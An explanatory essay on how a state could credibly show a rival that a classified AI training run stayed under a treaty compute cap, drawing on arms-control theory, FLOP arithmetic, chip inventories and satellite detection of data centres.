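# Making classified AI training claims credible to rival states without disclosure

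## What the state must prove and what it must hide

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, a program repeatedly feeds data to the model, measures its errors and corrects the weights, until the model does its task well. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised AI chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More FLOP has generally meant a more capable model, so proposals for limiting AI by treaty often rely on a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the FLOP that a state may use in one training run.

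Suppose a state has accepted a cap on the size of training runs and then trains a model for its armed forces in secret. The declaring state claims that the run stayed below the cap, and its rival must decide whether to believe the claim but cannot see inside the building where the chips are. Technical papers borrow two terms from cryptography and call the declaring state the prover and the rival the verifier. The prover must establish that the secret run was within the cap and that no larger run took place on chips the rival doesn't know about.

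A cap on computing is easier to verify than a limit on what a military model will do. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron signatures to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights give off no comparable signal about whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order, while computing leaves a footprint that outsiders can measure. But the amount of computing corresponds only loosely to the danger. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and that some models gain ability from extra computation when people use them, without a new training run. Even a perfect proof of compliance would therefore establish only the size of a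 training run, not the abilities of the finished model.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The accounts of US-Chinese talks up to November 2026 describe warnings, testing and human control of weapons, but no limit on training. After a summit in September, the White House announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The dialogue was to meet next by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

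By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA (2026), the US-funded broadcaster, cited Reuters reporting that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, and that the coming talks in Shenzhen would cover ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met there, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

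A compute cap between these two states is hypothetical, and it may not be the most likely agreement. Daley thinks a duty to declare large runs in advance is more plausible, because it lets both sides keep developing AI. But the problem of proof would hardly change, because each state would still have to show that its undeclared runs were below the size threshold.

### The public record on classified training

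Much of what newspapers call military AI is the use of models that companies trained elsewhere. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes in fields from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found from the contract papers that these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the department's classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms to deploy their systems in its classified Impact Level 6 and 7 environments, according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (The Straits Times, 2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the department was close to moving all its classified work from Anthropic's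 models to other suppliers'.

None of this requires a secret training run. A model can work with a secret document without being trained on it, so its weights don't change. Software fetches the relevant passage from a protected library, and the model drafts its answer from that text. Fortune (2026) described how government contractors use this method to separate what a model learned in training from what it retrieves.

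Training on classified data would change the models themselves, but there is little public evidence about it. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials wanted to test the approach first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* is based on the same report, so both articles depend on one anonymous source. They describe only a US plan and report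 no completed training run.

The plan starts from a copy of an existing model, and further training normally takes far less computing than building the model did. A state could therefore carry out a highly sensitive run well below any likely cap on computing. It would have no reason to hide the total amount of computing, but it would have a great deal to hide about the rest of the run.

### What a rival could do with the secrets

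The declaring state has at least seven things to protect, and a check on the FLOP total does not threaten them equally.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Would a check on the total expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, search for inputs that make it fail, try to extract the data behind it | Only if the check repeats part of the training |
| Training data | Work out what the state's sensors and agents have collected, and shut those sources off | Only if the check repeats part of the training |
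| Methods | Copy them and get a better model from the same compute | In part, since patterns of chip use hint at the design |
| Purpose | Prepare countermeasures before the system reaches the field | Indirectly, through who runs the site and when |
| Schedule | Act before the system is ready | Yes, if records of chip use carry dates |
| Location | Direct spies, saboteurs or missiles at the site | Yes, if anyone visits it or installs instruments |
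| Total capacity | Estimate how many more models the state could train in a crisis | Yes, because ruling out other runs means counting chips |

Weights and data are harder to separate than the table suggests. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon's plan would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the model. A thief who took the weights might therefore get some of the intelligence too. Methods become more valuable when a compute cap applies to both sides, because the side with the more efficient methods gets the better model.

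The lower rows of the table are difficult because the evidence of compliance and the secret are largely the same information. Daley says that a monitor checking whether a declared run stayed under a threshold might also learn how fast the state can mobilise computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work. Even totals alone would leak information if the rival received them regularly. Their pattern over time could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and gaps caused by outages could show how reliable the country's computing base is. The rival can also store the figures and analyse them years later with better tools. Daley infers these leaks rather than measuring them, but a security service would have to assume that something like them would occur.

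### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turned this difficulty into a general theory. Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreement, but they argue that agreements are rare because the inspections needed to verify them reveal too much. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, since a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect.

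They set out the argument as a bargaining game. One state may arm in secret, and the other watches. In each round a secret effort costs the first state *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. A deal saves the two sides together an amount *S*, the cost of the arms race or war that they avoid. Once newly armed, the cheater could expect *W* from a conflict; once the deal has collapsed, it can expect *V*. With δ as the weight that states give to the next round relative to the present one, covert cheating does not pay, and a deal can hold, when

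δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The left side is what the cheater would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure, which can happen because the effort succeeds and everyone learns of the new weapon or because monitoring catches it first. The right side is the gain from success minus the cost of trying. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum is higher for a capability that a state can build quickly and that would sharply shift the balance of power. If spies and satellites already provide that much transparency, the states can make a deal without inspections.

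If they do not, the arming state has to open up, but only to a limit. Openness improves the watcher's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors may also learn where to strike. Past some level of openness, the watcher would do better to exploit what it has seen than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is at or below this limit.

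In the model, if monitoring leaked nothing of military use, a deal would always exist, even if the monitoring were imperfect and however fast or decisive cheating might be. Leaks therefore prevent deals more than the temptation to cheat does. This is the best argument for putting engineering effort into checks that reveal whether a state has complied and very little else.

The result depends on the deal being worth having. Daley points out that a state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept any monitoring. Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that their model leaves out limits that also burden civilian industry. A cap on all training runs would be such a limit, so *S* could be much smaller for AI than for missiles.

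The ceiling depends mainly on what other secrets are kept in the building. Coe and Vaynman expect the risk to be highest at government sites, especially weapons factories and military bases, and a classified data centre surely belongs with them. Their worst case is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed those programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and war followed in 2003. A declaring state that keeps inspectors out of its data centre might also be innocent, and its rival would find that just as hard to tell.

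A state can have as much reason to hide weakness as strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, and that discovery would have undermined its guarantee to France. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards where any spy could see them. A state with fewer working AI chips than its rivals think would have the same reason as Britain to hide the shortage.

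The 1987 missile treaty is the encouraging case. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, and the final terms were narrower. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides signed knowing that some violations could go undetected.

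Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has arisen where the stakes were large. That doesn't show that it decided each outcome, because governments had other reasons to refuse inspectors, such as domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off, a counterfactual that no archive can confirm.

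### Between the missile silo and the fermenter

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, coded 24 kinds of armament on two properties to find which technologies make the trade-off worst. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, based on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can be turned into a weapon. A rival needs more access to detect cheating when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is high, each visit exposes more information unrelated to the agreement.

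American intelligence could distinguish Soviet long-range missiles in silos from space rockets, and watching the missiles revealed little else because they served few purposes. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles had failed, in large part because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. Once American intelligence could tell them apart, Washington stopped demanding inspections and the superpowers reached agreement. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the missiles than to the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman had credited.

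Biotechnology is hard to verify and hard to inspect without exposing secrets. The agents are microscopic, and the equipment is ordinary. As Daley puts it, a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The industry reaches into much of the economy, so an inspector would see trade secrets everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe place it in what they call the dead zone, along with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no arms control agreements on these technologies, and the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

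They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the signs of military purpose would lie deep in a system's code, which no state would show. The forecast deserves weight, but it goes beyond their evidence, because AI is not among the 24 technologies and their rules exclude components such as microprocessors. They suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than the capability itself, but admit that the other side would learn of a violation only after the damage was done. The reported understanding on human control of military decisions is a rule of that type and has the same weakness.

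Clusters of AI chips differ from AI code, and Daley places them between the silo and the fermenter. A large cluster is an industrial installation that needs power, cooling, networking and chips from a concentrated supply chain, all of which an outsider can look for. Yet one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons work, and these uses look alike from outside.

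If the cap applies to every training run, whatever its purpose, the rival doesn't have to decide whether a run is military. It only has to check a quantity against the cap, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material that could fuel either a reactor or a bomb. This removes much of the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe trace to low distinguishability between military and civilian uses. It does not solve the problem of integration, however. States could tolerate inspectors in nuclear plants because the plants stand mostly apart from the rest of a country's military power, whereas a classified data centre may hold the work of several secret programmes on the same racks.

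## Wording a claim that a rival can check

Before a rival can compare a quantity with a cap, both sides have to agree on what the quantity covers. A state that says "the run stayed under the limit" is claiming both that the declared computation took place as stated and that no undeclared computation took place. It could be honest about the declared run and still cheat by training a second model on the same chips or on chips at a secret site.

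Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the problem along this line into four subgoals, each of them a statement that the rival has to confirm:

- 1.A: the declared computation happened as described.
- 1.B: the computation, as described, obeys the rule.
- 2.A: the known data centres did no other large computation.
- 2.B: the state has no hidden data centres, or scattered chips working together, that are large enough for a violation.

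Under a compute cap, subgoal 1.B is simple. Once the rival accepts the declared total, it only has to compare that total with the cap. The other three subgoals are hard, and success at one doesn't make up for failure at another. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole arrangement is only about as reliable as its weakest part. If a rival would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden site only three times in ten, it should count on catching a cheater only three times in ten.

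### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a run follows from the hardware by one multiplication:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula to companies that must estimate the size of their training runs under the EU's AI Act. Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve on average. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. They report that language-model training typically reaches 20 to 60 per cent of the peak because chips have to wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish.

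Take a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a secret site with 20,000 chips of that speed, which trains a model for 100 days at 40 per cent utilization. These numbers are illustrative, and no government has agreed to them. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 69 per cent of the cap. At full speed the same chips would have performed 1.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, well over the cap. The size of the site therefore proves nothing.

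Compliance here depends on utilization. The site would exceed the cap at 58 per cent utilization, which is within the ordinary range. An inspector can count chips and look up their peak speed, but can learn their utilization only from evidence of what they were doing. The declared run left 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP of capacity unused, which in theory would be enough for a second, prohibited run, so subgoal 2.A matters even if the rival knows of every building.

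A smaller site with about 11,570 chips could not break the cap in 100 days, even if its chips ran at this peak speed without pausing. No real run comes near peak speed, but the rival should still use it in the calculation, because a determined cheater may run chips faster than is typical.

Another way to estimate the total is from the model instead of the chips. For most language models, the FLOP count is about six times the number of active parameters (the weights used at each step) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Erben and colleagues tested this formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. In the running example, a model with 400 billion parameters trained on about 29 trillion tokens would account for the declared total.

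Comparing the two estimates is a good test of honesty, but it requires knowing the size of the model and of its training data, which a military programme will want to hide. The test is also coarse, because the two methods can differ by a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. Doubling the example run's 6.9 × 10²⁵ would put it over the cap. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, and an error of that size would still leave the example run under the cap, at 9.0 × 10²⁵.

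### Claims about capacity and claims about use

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement can set its threshold in FLOP, the total work done, or in FLOP per second, the speed of the hardware. Under a limit on speed, a state would claim that its site could not have exceeded the cap (a capacity claim), and under a limit on total work, that the site did not exceed it (a usage claim).

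To check a capacity claim, the rival needs to know only the number and type of the chips, and that they cannot work together with chips elsewhere. Nobody has to examine the model, the data or the records of the training run. But the rival does learn how much computing power the site has. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns, as Daley does, that such figures could leak secrets. Baker and colleagues are less worried. They consider declarations of chip ownership less sensitive than declarations of chip use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

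The state cannot make a capacity claim for the 20,000-chip site unless it removes or disables about 8,430 chips, which might also signal good faith. Alternatively, it could stop training early. The site needs 58 days at full speed to reach the cap, so it could not have exceeded the cap if the chips provably stayed off after day 57. Koopmanschap and Barten include switching off in their control regime for cases where monitoring gives too little assurance. At this site, switching off after day 57 would mean giving up 43 per cent of the planned training.

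A state that makes a usage claim can keep all its chips and train for as long as it planned. But the evidence has to cover every chip for the entire period, including idle ones, since a chip with no record for an hour could have been used for anything in that time. These records also contain the programme's schedule and hints about its methods.

The state must also choose between claiming a bound ("below 10²⁶") and a specific figure ("6.9 × 10²⁵"). A specific figure reveals more, because a rival that already knows the number of chips and the length of the run can use it to calculate utilization, and from that infer how well the state's engineers keep a large cluster busy.

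| Claim | Example | What the rival learns | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, as a bound | "Fewer than 11,570 chips" | The site's maximum strength | Proof that no more chips are present or connected |
| Capacity, as a figure | "11,000 chips" | Its exact strength | A full count, repeated to catch changes |
| Use, as a bound | "Below 10²⁶ FLOP" | Compliance, if the records stay hidden | Records of all chips for the whole period |
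| Use, as a figure | "6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP" | The size of the run and, with other data, the state's efficiency | The same records, and a check that they give this number |

A rival given only a bare bound doesn't know how far the declared total is below the cap, so it can't tell how sensitive its search for undeclared computing has to be. Baker and colleagues note that small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one, and suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. In the running example, the danger is that undeclared chips do extra work on the declared model. The gap between the declared total and the cap is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 3,570 such chips could fill in 100 days at full speed. If the declared total may be 30 per cent too low, the gap shrinks to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fewer than 1,200 chips could fill it in the same time.

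A tighter bound is probably the best compromise for a site like this one. The state could declare that the run stayed below 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and commit to the exact figure in sealed records. The rival would learn how much room is left for cheating but could not derive the site's exact utilization.

### Terms to settle before the run

The state and its rival need to agree on definitions before the chips start, because afterwards each side will know which reading suits it.

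The cap's effect depends on the precision of the numbers used in training. AI chips can calculate with 32, 16 or 8 bits per number, and according to Erben and colleagues, each halving typically doubles the speed. If the site can train in 8-bit format, the most chips it could have without being able to exceed the cap in 100 days falls from 11,570 to about 5,790. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. That seems reasonable, because a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The cap should also cover integer operations, as the 2023 US reporting rule did. Some experimental models replace most of their multiplications with operations on single bits, which a cap on floating-point operations alone might not cover.

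A state could disguise the length of a training run by stopping at 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saving the weights, and resuming after the reporting period under a new name. Two such runs total 1.38 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the count has to track the model through its whole history. Erben and colleagues expect this tracking to become harder as developers move towards updating models continuously, with no clear start or end.

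A smaller question is whether a compute total should include work lost when a run restarts after a genuine hardware failure. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some component fails about every half hour, and the run has to resume from a saved copy. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count everything the hardware did, including repeated calculations and abandoned branches, because developers can otherwise hide large parts of a project. The Commission, however, lets companies leave out failed experiments, diagnostic tests and calculations repeated to save memory.

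For a secret site, counting everything is the better rule. Each exemption depends on what a calculation was for, and the rival could check that only by learning more about the programme. This is also a reason against an exemption that Casper and colleagues allow, for work done only to reduce risks to society. Counting everything penalises an honest state for its failures and safety tests, but the two sides can set the cap a little higher to compensate.

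Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is harder to cover with a cap. The Pentagon's reported plan would start from a copy of a company's model, whose original training may already exceed the cap. Counting that training would then make any further work a violation, while excluding it would let the state benefit from computation that the cap doesn't count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets separate limits. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the treaty.

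A limit of 10²³ FLOP would be very hard to check at a large site. The site in the example would reach it in three and a half hours, and it is less than a thousandth of what the chips could do in 100 days. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish violations that small from statistical noise. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a coarser rule that counts fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They find a statistically significant gain in a model's general performance at about that point. In the example, that would be 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a rival might be able to detect. But much less compute can improve a narrow skill, which may be what a military user wants.

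Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training a model from using it. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Producing the attempts takes the same kind of computation as ordinary use, so a cheater could record it as ordinary use. The Commission has a sensible rule for a similar case, data that one model generates to train another. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts as training.

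Developers sometimes also use distillation, in which they train a large "teacher" model and then use its output to train another model with less compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count it, and rivals surely should too, because Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in such ways can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

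Finally, the count has to cover runs split across sites. A state could truthfully claim that each of two 10,000-chip sites is too small to break the cap in 100 days, yet together they match the 20,000-chip site in the example. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a state that wants to evade a limit to spread its training across sites, perhaps over clusters of about 5,000 chips. They suggest restricting the data links between groups of chips, so that a group can still serve users but cannot exchange the much larger updates that joint training needs. A state could also train several models separately and combine them. The Commission adds up the computation behind all the parts. Erben and colleagues do the same when the weights are merged into a single set. But if the separate models become components of a larger one, they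 would by default count only the largest component, which they admit could hide FLOP.

With these points settled, the claim might read:

> None of our models has used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in total. This total counts operations at any precision and at all sites, including those used for the model's earlier versions, its teacher models, all repeated work and the generation of its training data.

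A rival could not verify from the chips alone that a training run stayed under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, because a count of total operations doesn't show which model they were for. A cruder claim is easier to verify, namely that all the AI chips at the site together performed fewer than 10²⁶ operations in a given period. If that claim is true, no run done entirely at the site in that period can have exceeded the cap, and nobody needs to sort the site's work into training, testing and use. The state would still have to show what weights it started from, and its other work at the site would count toward the limit.

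### What a total of operations misses

Recent evidence shows that the total number of operations used to train a model is only a loose guide to what it can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3 per cent of the cap in the running example, yet the draft treaty describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 analysis centres on the prospect that dangerous capabilities will need less and less compute. Baker and colleagues concede, in discussing limits on military AI, that a specialised military model may need little compute to begin with.

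Another gap is the computation used when people run the model, for instance to generate many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising this computation to 100 or 1,000 times the usual optimum can reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained at the cap. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such reductions, and that computation at use can replace training computation only within limits. Still, a site with 20,000 chips has plenty of computation available for this once training is over.

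Defenders of compute caps mostly accept these points and reply that the cap is a warning indicator. According to the draft treaty, limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, but compute is the available proxy. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, not to track a fixed level of ability. Models trained with more compute still tend to be better. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those from larger training runs predicted text more accurately. The compute used to train notable models also grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, even as algorithms improved. Baker and colleagues don't expect any fixed limit to hold back capabilities indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the frontier, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defences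 before those capabilities spread.

This reply is convincing for domestic regulation but weaker between rivals. In the EU, crossing the threshold leads to an evaluation of the model, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds. A rival cannot test a secret military model, so evidence of compliance would give it only modest reassurance, though evidence of a breach would still be a serious warning. A cap may also weaken the link between compute and capability that it relies on, because a state that cannot use more compute has a strong reason to invest in better algorithms.

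The two sides could lower the cap as algorithms improve. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing domestic thresholds every three or six months, a pace that few treaties could match. Each reduction would also mean that cheating takes fewer chips. About 1,160 chips running at full speed could break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, while about 116 could break a cap of 10²⁴ in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as these numbers fall.

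## Showing that no other chips are in use

Even if the rival had perfect evidence that the declared site in the example performed only 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would still know nothing about chips in another building. About 11,570 hidden chips running at peak speed could break the cap in 100 days, but their operators would have no reason to finish that quickly. In a year, about 3,170 chips could break the cap at peak speed, or 7,930 at the declared site's utilization of 40 per cent. The rival therefore has to establish that it has missed no more than a few thousand chips.

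Military secrecy makes this harder. If the agreement required each state to list every data centre, an unlisted one would itself be a breach, and a rival that found one would not need to learn what its chips were doing. But a state may refuse to list its military data centres, because a rival could use the list to choose targets. If the agreement lets the state leave those sites out, finding an unlisted site proves very little, because a permitted secret site and a prohibited one look the same from outside.

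One way round the refusal is to count chips instead of buildings. The state would declare how many chips its military sites hold without saying where they are, and the rival would check that number against what the chip makers have supplied. Scher and Thiergart have other reasons to prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, and a search for large buildings could miss a training run split across many small sites.

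### Keeping count of every chip

The accounts would work like those of a warehouse:

chips on hand = opening inventory + new chips − chips transferred out − chips lost or scrapped

The rival compares the result with the number of chips the state can show. Any missing chips might be running somewhere else.

New chips are the easiest to check. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its data centre. Secret factories for frontier AI chips are infeasible today, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain so for some years. However, the rival would learn the country's total computing power and a good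 deal about what its companies buy.

The two states would not be equally able to check each other's chip supplies. Most of these suppliers are in countries friendly to the United States, which could therefore learn much about the chips they sell to China, while China would have to trust records kept by its rival's partners. For chips that China makes itself, the United States would have to trust Chinese records.

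Sales records also don't show where chips go after delivery. The United States now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds the licence terms difficult to audit and enforce once the chips arrive. The first buyer may also be acting for someone else. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites reports of a smuggler who handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. Five orders of that size would supply enough chips to exceed the cap in the example.

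The opening inventory is the weakest entry because it has to cover chips sold before anyone kept joint accounts. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives an idea of the possible error. It estimates with 90 per cent confidence that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a national stock of about two million. An error of 11,570 chips would be 0.6 per cent of that stock, while the gap between Epoch's low and high estimates is more than 110 times that error.

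China could remove much of this uncertainty by declaring the smuggled chips, but that would expose supply routes it may still want to use. The problem also extends beyond China. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't establish where the chip is.

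The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments build the inventory from owners' reports, distributors' sales and financial records, and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centres. Owners would have to report every cluster larger than 16 H100s, so a cheater using only clusters too small to report would need more than 720 of them to assemble 11,570 chips. Owners of small clusters might also have to move their chips into larger, monitored centres and use them remotely. But the inventory would show the rival nearly all the country's AI computing, far more than it needs to see to check a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

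Transfers are safest if sender and receiver both record each chip's serial number, although the rival can see from these records where the state is building up its strength. Reported losses are easier to abuse, because chips do fail and a state can report a working chip as scrap. In a stock of two million, false reports for one chip in a hundred would free 20,000 chips for undeclared use, as many as the declared site holds. The two sides would need to keep the remains of scrapped chips, or destroy them together.

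Finally, spot checks test whether the listed chips are where they should be. If a fraction *f* of them is missing and an inspector examines *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the declaring state had moved 3,570 of its 20,000 declared chips elsewhere and left dummies in the racks, checking 16 chips would expose the fraud with 95 per cent probability. If the same number were missing from a national stock of two million, the inspector would have to check about 1,700. Both figures are manageable, provided the state accepts visits or brings the selected chips out for examination.

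This method can't find chips that were never on the list, however many chips the inspector checks. To find those, the rival has to pick serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' records and ask each chip's last known owner to show it. For a smuggled chip, that owner may be a shell company in a third country.

### What a rival can see from outside

National technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection) don't depend on the declaring state's accounts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says any such method should be very likely to detect a breach before the cheater has gained a meaningful advantage.

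Construction and cooling are the most visible signs of a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the massive chillers that keep equipment from overheating are hard to hide, and analysts can estimate a site's capacity fairly closely from satellite images, permits and hardware specifications. But the sites in such catalogues are enormous. Epoch AI measured 3.5 square kilometres at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 0.39 at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, about half a per cent of the Colossus site.

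Open-source analysts also depend on paperwork that a secret programme would avoid. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch estimated one site's computing capacity from land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of cooling equipment. For a military site, analysts might have only the images. Public data is incomplete even for ordinary sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list more than 500 systems, and estimated that these were only 10 to 20 per cent of those in existence.

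Electricity use can point to a data centre because the load is large and varies little between day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have similar loads, and the rival would need help from the local utility to see the records. Customs data and large payments may reveal purchases of chips or cooling equipment, at least if the buyer doesn't use intermediaries. Intercepted communications might reveal orders, plans or heavy data traffic between sites. Specialists' movements can also be a clue, for instance when known AI researchers stop publishing and join an obscure employer. None of these signs is conclusive, but together they can help an intelligence service decide where to look.

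Remote collection is much worse at showing how a known site is used, because the same chillers run whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that looks for the regular rhythm that training produces in a site's power draw. The program needs readings from a meter at the site, so a rival could not use it from a distance. Its developers tested it only on synthetic data because they had no real measurements.

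An intelligence service surely sees more than public researchers do, but how much more is unknown. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which suggests that it does not consider the capability mature.

### How large a site could stay hidden

The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls large-scale computing detectable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres that nobody is trying to hide if they draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents use. They rely on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

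The drop is explained by cooling equipment, which is less conspicuous at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 chips has a large water-cooled system that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels are enough, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. There are also more places to search when sites are smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

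These figures are discouraging for the cap in the example, because the 7,930 hidden chips that could break it in a year at ordinary utilization would draw about 8 megawatts, less than the size at which the classifier became reliable. Breaking the cap in 100 days would take about 28,900 chips at the same utilization, and their 29 megawatts would be much easier to spot. Slower cheating is therefore harder to spot, but it gives the rival more time to look for it.

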